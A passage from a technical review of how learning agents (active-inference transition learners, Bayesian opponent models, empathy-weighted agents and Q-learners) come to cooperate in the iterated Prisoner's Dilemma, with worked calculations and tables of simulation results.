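| 480 | Faster | 0.23 |
| 827 | Slower | 0.23 |

When the slower agent first cooperates, in round 30, its partner has already tried cooperating twice and failed, and would need 14 more defections before trying again. The slower agent's attempt delays its partner's next one further. The two never cooperate in the same round, and after round 827 neither cooperates again.

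### When an agent stops trying

The attempts end because an agent can become too pessimistic for any amount of mutual defection to change its mind. Mutual defection lowers y towards zero, and with it the right-hand side of the condition above, which approaches 1 but never goes below it. An agent whose p satisfies

2p + H(p) < 1

will therefore never cooperate from DD again. The two sides are equal at p ≈ 0.230. The agent updates p only when it cooperates from DD, so once it stops cooperating there, p stays where it is.

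After k failed attempts and no successes, p = 0.5/(1 + ηk). This falls below 0.230 when k exceeds about 1.17/η, which means four failures at η = 0.3 and six at η = 0.2, as in the table. It would take 118 failures at η = 0.01, but only one above η ≈ 1.17. A high learning rate only made identical agents cooperate sooner, but when the agents differ, it also leaves fewer chances to reach cooperation.

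In the example, the faster agent stops cooperating in round 480. The slower agent tries to cooperate once more, which has to fail because its partner no longer cooperates. From then on, both earn 2 points a round. Demekas and colleagues describe this as being trapped in the Nash equilibrium. In their plots of such pairs, the two agents' scores level off and never both favour cooperation at the same time.

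Only a small margin keeps the agents there. With p at 0.227, cooperating scores 1.99, and defecting approaches 2.00 as y goes to zero. These agents get no bonus for gaining information. Even a small one would at first outweigh that difference, because the agent has tried cooperating only a handful of times and defecting hundreds of times. But each further failure would widen the gap, to 0.10 after a fifth failure at η = 0.3, so the bonus might lead to only a few more attempts.

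The payoffs also affect these numbers. Demekas and colleagues vary how strongly their agents prefer some outcomes over others, but always keep the payoffs in the proportions 4, 3, 2 and 1. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, an agent gives up after about 1.8/η failures, or seven instead of four at η = 0.3. It also makes its first attempt sooner. Unequal pairs would probably cooperate more often with those payoffs.

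### Cooperating in the same round

Demekas and colleagues state that deterministic agents reach lasting cooperation only if both cooperate in the same round before either gives up on cooperating. It follows from the update rule that one such round is enough.

When both agents cooperate from DD, each raises its p and leaves its y unchanged. Cooperating from DD was already the better move, so both repeat it whenever they return there. They still have to learn to cooperate from CC, where they make the same lone attempts in the same order until both cooperate at once. These attempts take the pair through CD and DC, but as long as both keep defecting in those states, they return to DD and then to CC.

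The agents' learning rates can differ slightly, because an agent can change its move only between rounds. Every rate from 0.280 to 0.315 leads to a first attempt to cooperate after nine defections, so two agents with rates in that range make identical moves throughout the game. The range for 13 defections is narrower, from 0.194 to 0.210, and the range for 26 is only 0.097 to 0.101, so slow learners have to be matched more closely than fast ones.

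Agents outside each other's range can still meet on a later attempt. The table shows the results for an agent with η = 0.3 paired with several partners.

| Partner's learning rate | First joint cooperation | Lasting cooperation from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28 to 0.31 | Round 10 | Round 28 |
| 0.25 | Round 35 | Round 101 |
| 0.22 | Round 21 | Round 60 |
| 0.20 | Never | Never |
| 0.095 | Round 44 | Round 128 |

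A learning rate of 0.22 delays the partner's first attempt just enough to coincide with the faster agent's second, and a rate of 0.095 delays it until the third. A rate of 0.20 is much closer to the faster agent's 0.3 than 0.095 is, but the partner's first attempt then misses the faster agent's second by one round, and their attempts have no later chance to coincide. The partner's first attempt coincides with the second at rates from about 0.21 to 0.23, and with the third only at rates from about 0.094 to 0.097.

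This fits what Demekas and colleagues found when they simulated a grid of learning-rate pairs. Most of the cooperating pairs lie near the diagonal, where the two rates are similar, and the rest lie in thin, irregular strips that the researchers call tendrils. Pairs that cooperate sooner generally earn more, since they spend fewer rounds in mutual defection.

A pair that settles on cooperation late ends up with a stronger preference for it. Identical agents at η = 0.3 end up scoring cooperation from CC 0.33 higher than defection. In the pair with rates of 0.3 and 0.095, the faster agent's margin approaches 0.75, because it defects from CC 39 times instead of nine before it settles on cooperation. Demekas and colleagues plot a cooperating pair from one of the tendrils, and its margin also levels off at around 0.75.

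It is hard to tell from these results how common cooperation is among unequal learners, because the paper presents the sweeps as coloured grids and does not count the pairs that succeed. The share would also depend on the range and spacing of the rates in the grid, since the narrowest strips could fall between two grid points. The simulations also involve only two players. In a large population, each agent averages over many partners, so it does not need to match the timing of any one of them. Wolfe and Plotkin find that unequal rates help cooperation in populations of gradient learners.

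### Choosing with some randomness

Demekas and colleagues also let the agents choose at random, with the better move more likely. If cooperating scores d points less than defecting, the agent cooperates with probability

1/(1 + e^(αd))

The parameter α sets how closely the agent follows its scores. At α = 0 it cooperates or defects with equal probability, and as α grows it approaches the deterministic agent. At the start of the game d is 1, so the agent cooperates with a probability of 27% at α = 1 and less than 1% at α = 5.

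Randomness makes it much easier for two agents to cooperate at the same time. At α = 1, two new agents both cooperate in about 7% of rounds, so they can expect to do so within about 14 rounds whatever their learning rates. Randomness also means that no agent stops cooperating completely. The pessimistic agents in the earlier example had a gap of roughly 0.1 or less between their scores, and with a gap of 0.1, an agent would cooperate in 48% of rounds at α = 1 and 27% at α = 10.

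In the simulations, noisy agents reached cooperation for more combinations of learning rates on average than deterministic agents did. Cooperation was still most frequent when both agents had the same learning rate, and it became less frequent as the rates moved apart. Agents with similar rates also earned the most. Demekas and colleagues suggest that noise widens the range of cooperation because it gives agents a chance to escape continuous defection and learn the value of cooperating.

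Noise can also undo cooperation. Deterministic agents that settle into CC never defect from it again, so they don't find out that a lone defection there earns 4 points, but noisy agents can find this out by accident. Suppose an agent with η = 0.3 has learned to cooperate from CC after nine defections that all met defection, so its y there is 0.14. Two accidental defections that meet cooperation raise y to 0.26. Defecting then scores 3.08, more than the 3.00 from certain mutual cooperation, and the agent starts to defect on purpose.

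Noisy players draw their moves separately, so if each settled into a fixed chance of cooperating in each state, neither player's move would carry any information about the other's. An agent's p and y for a state would then converge on the same number. Defecting would score exactly one point more than cooperating, and the agent would cooperate with probability 1/(1 + e^α) in every state. Noisy agents of this kind therefore can't sustain a high rate of cooperation indefinitely, although it could last a long time when α is high and slips are rare. The cooperation in the noisy sweeps appeared in games of limited length, and in longer games it would probably fade or come and go.

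Noisy agents visit all four game states, so they learn more varied rules. Demekas and colleagues tested agents from pairs with unequal learning rates, random choices or both, and found Pavlov, always defect, always cooperate and variants of tit for tat. Among the deterministic pairs above, the agents with rates of 0.3 and 0.22 end up with Pavlov, and those with rates of 0.3 and 0.2 end up with always defect.

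Deterministic pairs rarely get the experience an agent needs to learn always cooperate. The agent has to find that cooperating tends to meet cooperation and defecting tends to meet defection after all four outcomes (CC, CD, DC and DD). To learn tit for tat, it has to find this after DC but not after CD. The agent learns these patterns from one partner's behaviour over one stretch of the game, so chance plays a large part in which rule it learns. The paper doesn't report how often each rule appeared or which learning rates produced it, and leaves that classification to future work.

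### When moves go wrong

*Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (Mahadew and Shock, 2026) takes the model of Demekas and colleagues as its baseline and adds a different kind of noise. Each player's chosen move is flipped with a fixed probability, so a player may mean to cooperate but defect by mistake. The paper uses payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and adds terms to the expected free energy that reward an agent for reducing its uncertainty about the current state and the transition probabilities.

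They also vary how often an agent updates its transition estimates, from every 5 rounds to every 50. Updating less often also slows learning, but not in the same way as lowering η. The next table shows how often two baseline agents with the same settings cooperated with each other when they planned one round ahead. Each figure averages five games of 1,000 rounds. The last row shows the highest rate that errors allow if both players always intend to cooperate.

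| Rounds between updates | No errors | 5% errors | 10% errors | 15% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Highest possible | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

Without errors, the agents that update most often do best, because they reach cooperation sooner. With errors, infrequent updating preserves cooperation much better. At 15% errors, agents that update every 50 rounds still cooperate in about half of all rounds, while those that update every 5 rounds hardly cooperate at all. Mahadew and Shock attribute the difference to frequent updates, which amplify the swings that errors cause in the agents' estimates.

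When Mahadew and Shock removed the information-seeking terms, their agents sustained cooperation only at trivial error rates. These agents differ from those of Demekas and colleagues in payoffs and in the source of the noise, so the result does not carry over directly. But it suggests that the agents of Demekas and colleagues, which lack these terms, would struggle to cooperate if their moves sometimes went wrong.

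The same experiments show the weakness of planning only one round ahead. Against a player who always uses tit for tat, with no errors, baseline agents that planned one round ahead almost never cooperated and averaged between 1.04 and 1.13 points, close to the 1 point for mutual defection. Those that planned three rounds ahead and updated every 5 rounds cooperated in 96% of rounds and averaged 2.97. Tit for tat responds to the agent's previous move, so the agent's current move doesn't affect what the other player does in the same round. A one-round planner learns this and defects. An agent has to plan at least two rounds ahead to see that cooperating now will bring cooperation in the next round.

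## Bayesian agents that model the opponent separately

The transition learner doesn't model the other player separately. If the other player has usually cooperated when the learner did, the learner's table doesn't show whether the other player would have cooperated anyway. When both players become more cooperative over the same stretch of a game, their moves are correlated, although neither player's move causes the other's.

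*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of Bayesian agent. A *decoupled* agent has beliefs about its environment, including the other players, and treats its own choice as separate. An *embedded* agent has beliefs about a whole universe that includes its own decision rule, so its choice can be evidence about what similar agents will choose. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, a single round against an exact copy, a decoupled agent defects because it treats the copy's move as separate from its own. An embedded agent that believes similar agents act alike cooperates because it expects the copy to do the same.

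Identical transition learners come to act like embedded agents, although they only count outcomes and have no notion of similarity. An agent that models its opponent separately usually doesn't reach cooperation this way, so it needs another reason to cooperate, such as a forecast that cooperation will pay, concern for the opponent's payoff, or a rule of reciprocating the opponent's moves.

### One belief for each player

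Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré (2025), in *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions*, replace the four joint states with one belief for each player. The belief about an opponent ranges from "defector" to "cooperator" and amounts to a probability of cooperating. In every round the agent predicts the opponent's state from its previous belief, then corrects the prediction after seeing the opponent's move, using an approximation to Bayes' rule. To score one of its own moves, it multiplies the separate predictions to get the probability of each joint outcome. The score is the sum of expected payoff and an entropy bonus, as for the agents of Demekas and colleagues, plus a bonus for moves that would improve the agent's transition estimates.

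The paper's equations don't fully separate the opponent from the agent. In them, the opponent's next move depends on the opponent's last state and on the move the agent is about to make, so the agent can still learn that the two moves are correlated within a round. But the agent's own previous move is not an input, so the model, unlike the joint table, can't represent an opponent who plays tit for tat.

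These agents revise their beliefs about the opponent every round but update their transition estimates only after a random interval of 18 to 30 rounds, which keeps the agents from learning in sync. The learning rate stays at 1 throughout, so the experiments don't show its effect.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues list the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma but report experiments on two related games. In Chicken, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players (T = 4, S = 3, R = 2, P = 1). In the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation is the best (R = 4, T = 3, P = 2, S = 1). The agents played 500 rounds of Chicken. The payoffs then shifted over ten rounds to those of the Stag Hunt, which the agents played for another 500.

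In one two-player run, the agents mixed cooperation and defection in Chicken until about round 250, when one settled on defecting and the other on cooperating. After the payoffs changed, they swapped roles. The defector expected its partner to cooperate, so cooperating was now worth 4 and defecting 3. The cooperator expected its partner to defect, so defecting was worth 2 and cooperating 1. Each was responding to the other's earlier behavior, which changed when they swapped. After a period of confusion, both cooperated.

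In 50 such runs, most pairs ended in mutual cooperation. With three players, all 50 groups cooperated when two hunters were enough to catch the stag, and none did when it took all three. Groups that first played the easier version could cooperate in the harder one.

In the Stag Hunt, a self-interested player will cooperate if it expects the other player to, because cooperating is then its best choice. This result doesn't carry over to the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player that expects cooperation gains more by defecting.

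### Giving weight to the other player's payoff

Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, test prediction and concern for the other player separately, in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Their agent scores each move by

(1 − λ) × its own expected payoff + λ × the partner's expected payoff

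where λ, the *empathy* parameter, runs from 0 to 1 and stays fixed during the game.

A little arithmetic shows what λ has to be. Let q be the agent's estimate of the chance that its partner will cooperate. By cooperating instead of defecting, the agent gives up 2 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, or 1 + q on average. Its partner gains 3 points if it cooperates and 4 if it defects, or 4 − q on average. Weighting the two amounts by 1 − λ and λ gives

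advantage of cooperating = 5λ − (1 + q)

With λ at 0 this is negative for every q, so the agent defects whatever it forecasts. Above 0.4 it is positive for every q, so the agent always cooperates. In between, the weighting turns the game into Chicken, and the agent cooperates if it expects defection and defects if it expects cooperation, the reverse of reciprocity.

The agent learns about its partner with a *particle filter*, a large set of weighted guesses. Each guess specifies how inclined the partner is to cooperate, how strongly it reciprocates, how consistently it acts and how much empathy it has. After each round, the agent multiplies the weight of every guess by the probability of the partner's actual move under that guess, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Suppose two guesses have equal weight, and the partner cooperates with probability 0.9 under one and 0.3 under the other.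 If the partner cooperates, their weights become 0.75 and 0.25, and the predicted probability of cooperation rises from 0.60 to 0.75.

The size of each step in this update depends on how much the guesses disagree, not on a learning rate. A separate *reliability* score, based on how closely the guesses agree, sets how much the agent relies on the learned prediction rather than a fixed one for a self-interested partner. Early in a game the score is low, so new evidence has little influence on behaviour.

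The table gives the outcomes of 100-round games between two agents of the same kind, averaged over 25 runs.

| Both agents | Rounds of mutual cooperation | Rounds of mutual defection |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0, no learning about the partner | 0% | 100% |
| λ = 0, learning about the partner | 0% | 96% |
| λ = 0.6, learning about the partner | 95% | 0% |

Cooperation in these pairs comes from caring about the other's payoff. Learning helped a little near the threshold. Against a partner with λ = 0.7, it raised mutual cooperation from 46.9% to 52.8% for an agent with λ = 0.4, but only from 1.8% to 2.2% for one with λ = 0.2. The effect is small because, in the formula, changing q from 0 to 1 shifts the balance by one point, whereas changing λ from 0 to 1 shifts it by five.

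The paper gives conflicting figures for the threshold. With the partner's λ at 0.7, the agent's at 0.2 and learning switched off, one experiment produced mutual cooperation in 49% of rounds and another in 1.8%. The agents choose with some randomness, and at the paper's usual setting the formula gives an agent about a 50% chance of cooperating if it is sure its partner will defect, and 1.8% if it is sure its partner will cooperate. The two experiments probably gave the agent different predictions of its partner's move. The threshold could therefore be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.4, but this doesn't affect the results in the table, where λ is well outside that range.

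Unconditional concern is easy to exploit. Albarracin and colleagues paired an agent whose λ was 0.6 with one that always defects. The first agent predicted the defections almost perfectly but still cooperated in at least 97% of rounds, earning 0 points a round while its partner earned 5. Better prediction couldn't prevent this, because the agent's forecasts don't affect λ.

Prediction matters more when the agent plans further ahead. Against tit for tat, an agent with λ at 0.3 cooperated in 47% of rounds when it planned one round ahead and 95% when it planned two, and its average payoff rose from 2.37 to 2.93. Mahadew and Shock's agents also needed to plan further ahead to cooperate with tit for tat. But when the partner had the same empathy and planned only one round ahead, mutual cooperation fell from 20% to 14% when the agent planned three rounds ahead instead of one. The partner's next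 move hardly depended on the agent's last one, so the agent gained little by cooperating.

### Copying an inferred strategy

A player can also respond to what it learns without calculating payoffs. Patra, Sengupta and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring to cooperate*, study a Bayesian player facing a *reactive* opponent, which cooperates with probability p if the player cooperated in the previous round and with probability q if the player defected. The opponent has already seen the move it responds to, so a difference between p and q does reflect an effect of the player's move.

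The player considers 121 combinations of p and q, in steps of 0.1, and starts by giving each the same probability. After each round it updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule. If c is the player's own chance of cooperating in the previous round, the chance that the opponent now cooperates is

p × c + q × (1 − c)

The player then picks the most likely combination and adopts it as its own strategy. Patra and colleagues call this Bayesian tit for tat, because the player copies the opponent's whole pattern of behaviour rather than just its last move. A less reciprocal version scales down both probabilities of cooperating, and a more generous version scales down both probabilities of defecting.

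This player also has no learning rate, but its first step is as large as possible. Suppose c is 0.5 and the opponent cooperates in round 1. The most likely combination is then p = q = 1, so the player adopts it and cooperates with certainty in round 2, even though that combination's probability has only risen from 0.8% to 1.7%. If the opponent had defected, the player would have defected with certainty. An agent that averaged over all 121 combinations would have changed its behavior much less. The player settles down as evidence builds up. In an example with p = 0.8 and q = 0.3, its beliefs had converged near the true values after 500 rounds.

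Patra and colleagues tested the copying player against 2,601 reactive strategies in games of 700 rounds, averaging over 10,000 trials. Cooperating costs 1 point and gives the other player r points, where r is 2 or 10. In a direct contest, the reactive opponent earns more than the copying player when p + q is below 1 and less when it is above 1, regardless of r. Early in the game, the copying player tries many strategies and behaves roughly like one that cooperates half the time, so an opponent more cooperative than that gives more than it gets. Once the copying player has found the opponent's strategy, the two earn about the same.

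Patra and colleagues asked whether a few players using one strategy could spread through a population using the other. When later rounds count almost fully, they roughly estimate that two copying players average (r − 1)/2 each, because they sometimes lock into cooperation and sometimes into defection. A player who always defects averages r/4 against a copying player. At r = 10 that is 4.5 points against 2.5, so a few defectors can't spread through a population of copying players. But a few copying players can't establish cooperation in a population of defectors either, because they lose a little in each game while they are learning.

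Cooperation here comes from conditional reciprocity. The player never calculates whether cooperating raises its own payoff, though this would be easy to do. With little discounting, cooperating loses the player 1 point now and raises the opponent's chance of cooperating next round by p − q, which is worth r(p − q). Against the opponent with p = 0.8 and q = 0.3, a self-interested player would gain by cooperating at r = 10 but only break even at r = 2. Patra and colleagues suggest, as future work, a learner that plays its best response.

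### Caring only about players of the same kind

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, combine concern for the other player with reciprocity. Their agent, the *Bayesian Reciprocator*, chooses the move with the highest value of

own payoff + b × the other player's payoff

where b is its current belief that the other player is also a Bayesian Reciprocator. This is the same kind of weighting as in the empathy model, with λ equal to b/(1 + b). A belief of 0 corresponds to a λ of 0, a belief of one half to a third, and certainty to one half. The concern therefore grows or shrinks with the evidence.

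The Reciprocator starts with b at 0.5, which makes it inclined to cooperate, and divides the rest of its belief equally among the other types it might meet. In the simplest case, these are a selfish type, which values only its own payoff, and an altruistic type, which values both payoffs equally. After each move, it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, allowing for the chance that the other player made a mistake.

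That allowance for mistakes determines how fast the players learn. Suppose a player can give up 1 point so that the other gains 3, which means a Reciprocator gives whenever b is above one third. The other player moves first and gives nothing. If 2.5% of moves go wrong, b drops from 0.50 to about 0.05. If 20% go wrong, the refusal could easily be an accident, and b drops only to 0.29. When mistakes are more common, the players need longer games to identify each other.

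The Reciprocator must also judge why the other player defected. A Reciprocator defects after meeting a defection, and a partner that mistook this for selfishness would start a feud. To prevent this, each agent must estimate what the other believes about it, which could lead to an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid the chain by assuming that both players know they have seen the same moves. Each then needs only the beliefs that an outsider would form from those moves. The outsider knows that a Reciprocator might defect after being defected on, so b falls much less after such a defection than after an unprovoked one.

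In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, the Reciprocator competed with always defect, always cooperate, tit for tat, generous tit for tat, Pavlov and several others in simulated populations of 100. Types spread according to their own payoffs, so concern for others helped a type spread only if it raised those payoffs. Without the Reciprocator, Pavlov was the most common type when mistakes were rare and games long, and always defect took over in most other conditions. When the Reciprocator was included, it was the most common type under nearly all the conditions tested, and average payoffs rose. The fixed cooperative rules collapsed once more than 10% of moves were mistakes, but the Reciprocator still outcompeted the other types at two to three times that rate. This was partly because it weighs a long record of play, so one defection after many cooperative rounds barely changes b, whereas Pavlov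 and tit for tat react to every defection in the same way.

It also did well against selfish and altruistic players in games whose payoffs changed every round. It became the most common type once pairs met for at least three rounds, and in nine-round games it outcompeted selfish players as long as fewer than about 30% of moves went wrong. It was much more sensitive to errors in perceiving moves, because the shortcut relies on players sharing the same beliefs, and players who see different things don't. In games where players met only once but could watch each other play, selfish players won when observers misread 7.5% or more of the moves.

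The Reciprocator cooperates because it gives weight to the other player's payoff, but that weight is conditional, so defectors can't exploit it for long. Albarracin and colleagues propose a similar change to their own model, letting λ depend on what the agent infers about its partner. The Reciprocator has an advantage that an agent in an unfamiliar setting would lack, because its starting beliefs cover the types of opponent in the tournament. The simulations don't show how it would fare against a strategy missing from those beliefs.

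## Q-learning against a copy of itself

The Bayesian agents cooperate because they care about their partner or reciprocate its moves. A Q-learner does neither, but Bertrand and colleagues proved that a Q-learner playing against a copy of itself can switch from always defecting to playing Pavlov.

The payoffs are T = 2 + g, R = 2g, P = 2 and S = g, with g between 1 and 2. The experiments use g = 1.8, which gives payoffs of 3.8, 3.6, 2 and 1.8. Cooperating then lowers a player's own payoff by 0.2 points and raises the other player's by 1.8, compared with 1 and 2 points under the transition learners' payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1. The discount factor γ is 0.6.

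Two copies that start in DD and never explore reach only DD and CC, so only four of the eight Q-values in their shared table can change. These are Q(DD, D), Q(DD, C), Q(CC, D) and Q(CC, C). Q(DD, D) is the estimated long-run value of defecting from DD, and the other three are defined the same way.

### From always defect to Pavlov

The proof without exploration assumes that the table ranks defection above cooperation in every state and that the game opens in DD.

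**Steady defection.** Both players defect, receive P and return to DD. Only Q(DD, D) changes:

Q(DD, D) ← Q(DD, D) + α × [ P + γ × Q(DD, D) − Q(DD, D) ]

The update stops changing the estimate at P/(1 − γ), the value of mutual defection forever, which is 5 here. In each round, the distance from that value shrinks by the factor

1 − α(1 − γ)

At α = 0.1 this is 0.96. Q(DD, C) keeps its initial value because neither player cooperates. If that value is above 5, the falling estimate for defection, Q(DD, D), eventually drops below it. Both players then cooperate from DD, and the rule in the table has become lose-shift.

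**Alternation.** The players cooperate from DD and reach CC, where the table still favours defection, so they defect and return to DD. Two entries now change in turn:

Q(DD, C) ← (1 − α) × Q(DD, C) + α × [ R + γ × Q(CC, D) ]

Q(CC, D) ← (1 − α) × Q(CC, D) + α × [ P + γ × Q(DD, C) ]

Q(DD, C) and Q(CC, D) converge to 7.5 and 6.5, their values when the players alternate forever between CC and DD. If Q(CC, C) started above 6.5, Q(CC, D) must eventually fall below Q(CC, C). From then on the players also cooperate from CC, which makes their rule Pavlov.

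The proof also has to show that the pair doesn't return to steady defection first. While Q(CC, D) is above Q(CC, C), each update moves Q(DD, C) towards a target above R + γ × Q(CC, C). That target is above Q(CC, C) as long as Q(CC, C) is below the value of cooperating forever. If Q(DD, D) is also below Q(CC, C), Q(DD, C) stays above Q(DD, D).

**Steady cooperation.** Once the players stay in CC, only Q(CC, C) changes. It rises toward R/(1 − γ) = 9, and its distance from that limit again shrinks by the factor 1 − α(1 − γ) each round. Because it only rises, it stays above Q(CC, D).

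### A worked example

Suppose the table starts with Q(DD, D) = 7, Q(DD, C) = 6, Q(CC, D) = 9 and Q(CC, C) = 7.5, and α is 0.1. The players switch to cooperating from DD when Q(DD, D) falls below 6, so its distance from 5 has to fall from 2 to below 1. Since 0.96¹⁷ ≈ 0.4996, this takes 17 rounds, and the first cooperation comes in round 18.

For any starting values, the length of steady defection is about

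ln[ (Q(DD, D) − P/(1 − γ)) / (Q(DD, C) − P/(1 − γ)) ] / (α(1 − γ))

In the example this is ln 2/0.04 ≈ 17.3 rounds. This differs slightly from the exact count because the formula is an approximation for small α. The next table shows the example through to the end.

| Rounds | What both players do | Entries that change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 17 | Defect | Q(DD, D) falls from 7 to just under 6 |
| 18 to 33 | Cooperate in even rounds, defect in odd rounds | Q(DD, C) rises from 6 to 7.38; Q(CC, D) falls from 9 to 7.41 |
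| 34 onwards | Cooperate | Q(CC, C) rises from 7.5 towards 9 |

Bertrand and colleagues show that each phase takes on the order of 1/α rounds. Here, steady defection lasts about 1.7/α rounds and alternation about 1.5/α. With the same starting values, other learning rates give these times:

| α | First cooperation | Lasting cooperation from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Round 174 | Round 320 |
| 0.1 | Round 18 | Round 34 |
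| 0.5 | Round 5 | Round 9 |

### Starting values that lead to cooperation

The theorem requires the starting values to satisfy

P/(1 − γ) < Q(DD, C) < (P + γR)/(1 − γ²) < Q(CC, C) < R/(1 − γ)

together with Q(DD, D) < Q(CC, C). At the payoffs in the experiments, the chain reads

5 < Q(DD, C) < 6.5 < Q(CC, C) < 9

In words, the agent's starting value for cooperating from DD must be higher than the value of mutual defection forever. Its starting value for cooperating from CC must be higher than the value of alternating forever but lower than the value of mutual cooperation forever. Computer scientists call such starting values *optimistic* because they are higher than what the agent is currently earning, so it eventually tries the untried move.

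In a conference presentation by Bertrand and colleagues, a pair that met none of the requirements defected throughout. A pair that met only the lower limit on Q(DD, C) alternated between lose-shift and always defect. Such a pair does try cooperating, but Q(CC, D) never stays below 6.5, so it can't stay below an estimate for cooperation that started below 6.5.

The requirements are stricter than necessary. The proof does not use the upper limit on Q(DD, C). A pair that starts with Q(DD, C) = 7, Q(DD, D) = 7.2 and the other values from the example still reaches Pavlov.

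A designer who doesn't know the payoffs can't calculate optimistic values. Bertrand and colleagues suggest finding them by first running the algorithm with an exploration rate of one half, which makes both players move at random. Against a random player, defecting earns (3.8 + 2)/2 = 2.9 points a round, so Q(s, D) becomes 2.9/0.4 = 7.25 in every state. Cooperating once and then defecting is worth 0.2 less, or 7.05.

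These values don't meet the stated requirements, because Q(DD, C) is above 6.5 and Q(DD, D) is above Q(CC, C), but they still lead to cooperation. With α = 0.1 and exploration then switched off, the update rule produces the first cooperation in round 4 and lasting cooperation from round 10. Random play leaves the agent's value estimates too high because its partner cooperates half the time. When the partner then defects every time, the estimated value of defecting falls first.

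### Adding exploration

When each player makes its lower-rated move with probability ε, their moves sometimes differ, and all eight Q-values can change. An accidental cooperation can shift these values toward either cooperation or defection. If the second player cooperates by accident in DD, the first receives 3.8 for defecting, so Q(DD, D) rises and the players may take longer to try cooperation.

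The second theorem covers this case, assuming the same starting values and an ε small enough for Pavlov to be a *fixed point*, meaning that the Q-values of a pair playing Pavlov still rank Pavlov's moves highest. Let δ be the acceptable probability of failure. If α is at most a constant times log(1/ε)/log(1/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ the pair reaches Pavlov or lose-shift within O(1/α) rounds.

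The proof bounds the effect of stray moves. One update changes a Q-value by at most α(T − S)/(1 − γ), which is 5α at these payoffs. If there are few enough stray moves, the untried entries stay near their starting values and the pair follows the same path as before. A low learning rate lengthens the phases, so more stray moves occur, but each has less effect and they tend to average out.

The guarantee is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The paper uses "cooperative" for any strategy other than always defect, including lose-shift, and two lose-shift players average 2.8 points, halfway between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. The theorem also covers only whether a pair reaches one of these strategies, not how long it stays there if it keeps exploring.

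The bound on stray moves is also very loose. For the 17 rounds of steady defection in the worked example, it guarantees nothing unless ε is below about four in a million. Yet at ε = 0.01 there is a 71% chance that neither player explores in those rounds, and then the switch happens on schedule. The evidence for cooperation at realistic exploration rates therefore comes from the experiments.

### What the experiments found

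Bertrand and colleagues ran the algorithm 100 times for 2,000 rounds at each combination of α and ε, starting from optimistic values. More runs ended in cooperation when α and ε were small, and none did at ε = 0.2. In a separate set of runs with α = 0.1, the Q-values at ε = 0.01 followed almost the same path as without exploration. Fewer runs reached cooperation as ε rose to 0.05 and 0.10.

They also varied g between 1.75 and 1.9 without exploration. With a higher g, a player gives up less by cooperating, and the pair reached both lose-shift and Pavlov sooner.

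The paper explains the failure at ε = 0.2 by stating that Pavlov is no longer stable there. That doesn't fit its own formula for the Q-values of a pair playing Pavlov. At these payoffs, the formula gives the advantage of cooperating over defecting, in CC or DD, as

0.6 × (1 − 2ε) × (1.6 − 3.6ε) − 0.2

This advantage stays positive until ε reaches about 0.255, so Pavlov is still a fixed point at ε = 0.2, but the advantage there is small. The table compares it with the advantage of defecting for a pair that always defects, which is 0.2 at every exploration rate.

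| ε | Pavlov: advantage of cooperating | Always defect: advantage of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

Random fluctuations can reverse a narrow advantage more easily. Meylahn and Schäfer use this comparison to predict which strategy two independent learners will play more of the time. In this setting, their rule favours Pavlov up to ε = 1/6 and always defect above it. The absence of cooperation at ε = 0.2 fits this rule, although Meylahn and Schäfer derived it for players with separate tables.

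The researchers then replaced the table with a small neural network that estimates the Q-values, a method called deep Q-learning. They trained the network first against a random player, then against itself while ε fell from 0.5 to 0.01, with γ at 0.8. In five runs, the players went from always defect to Pavlov, but by a different route. The players began cooperating after CD, then after DD and then after CC. They returned to defecting after CD only around iteration 6,000, completing the Pavlov strategy.

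The route may have differed because exploration took the players into CD and DC, and because a network can't change its estimate for one state without shifting its estimates for others. The result shows that the final outcome doesn't depend on having a separate entry for each state. It doesn't test the shared-table assumption, because the network still played itself.

### Comparison with the transition learners

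Demekas and colleagues' transition learners go through the same three strategies in the same order as the Q-learners, although they learn something quite different. In both models, an untried move keeps its initial estimate while the estimate for the familiar move gets worse. The next table compares the two models, using the worked example for the Q-learners.

| | Identical transition learners | Q-learners with a shared table |
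|---|---|---|
| What worsens during steady defection | The estimated chance that the other player cooperates when the agent defects | The estimated long-run value of defecting from DD |
| What stays the same | An estimated 0.5 chance that the other player cooperates when the agent cooperates | The starting value of Q(DD, C) |
| Source of optimism | The uniform prior and the entropy bonus | The starting Q-values |
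| First cooperation after | 2.5/η rounds | 1.7/α rounds |
| Lasting cooperation after | 7.6/η rounds | 3.2/α rounds |
| How far the agent looks ahead | One round | All later rounds, discounted by γ |

Halving the learning rate roughly doubles every waiting time in both models and doesn't change the order of events. The times can't be compared between models, because the two learning rates work differently. The transition learner's estimated chance that defection meets cooperation takes 1/η rounds to halve the first time and 2/η rounds the second. But the Q-learner's distance from its final value halves every 17 rounds at α = 0.1, however long it has been playing.

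The more important difference is that the designer of a Q-learner can choose any starting values, whereas the payoffs alone determine whether a transition learner with a uniform prior ever tries cooperating. If Q(DD, C) starts at 4.9 instead of 5.1, two Q-learners that don't explore will defect forever.

The transition learner's uniform prior assumes that the other player cooperates half the time. The Q-learner starts with the same expectation, which it acquires by practising against random moves.

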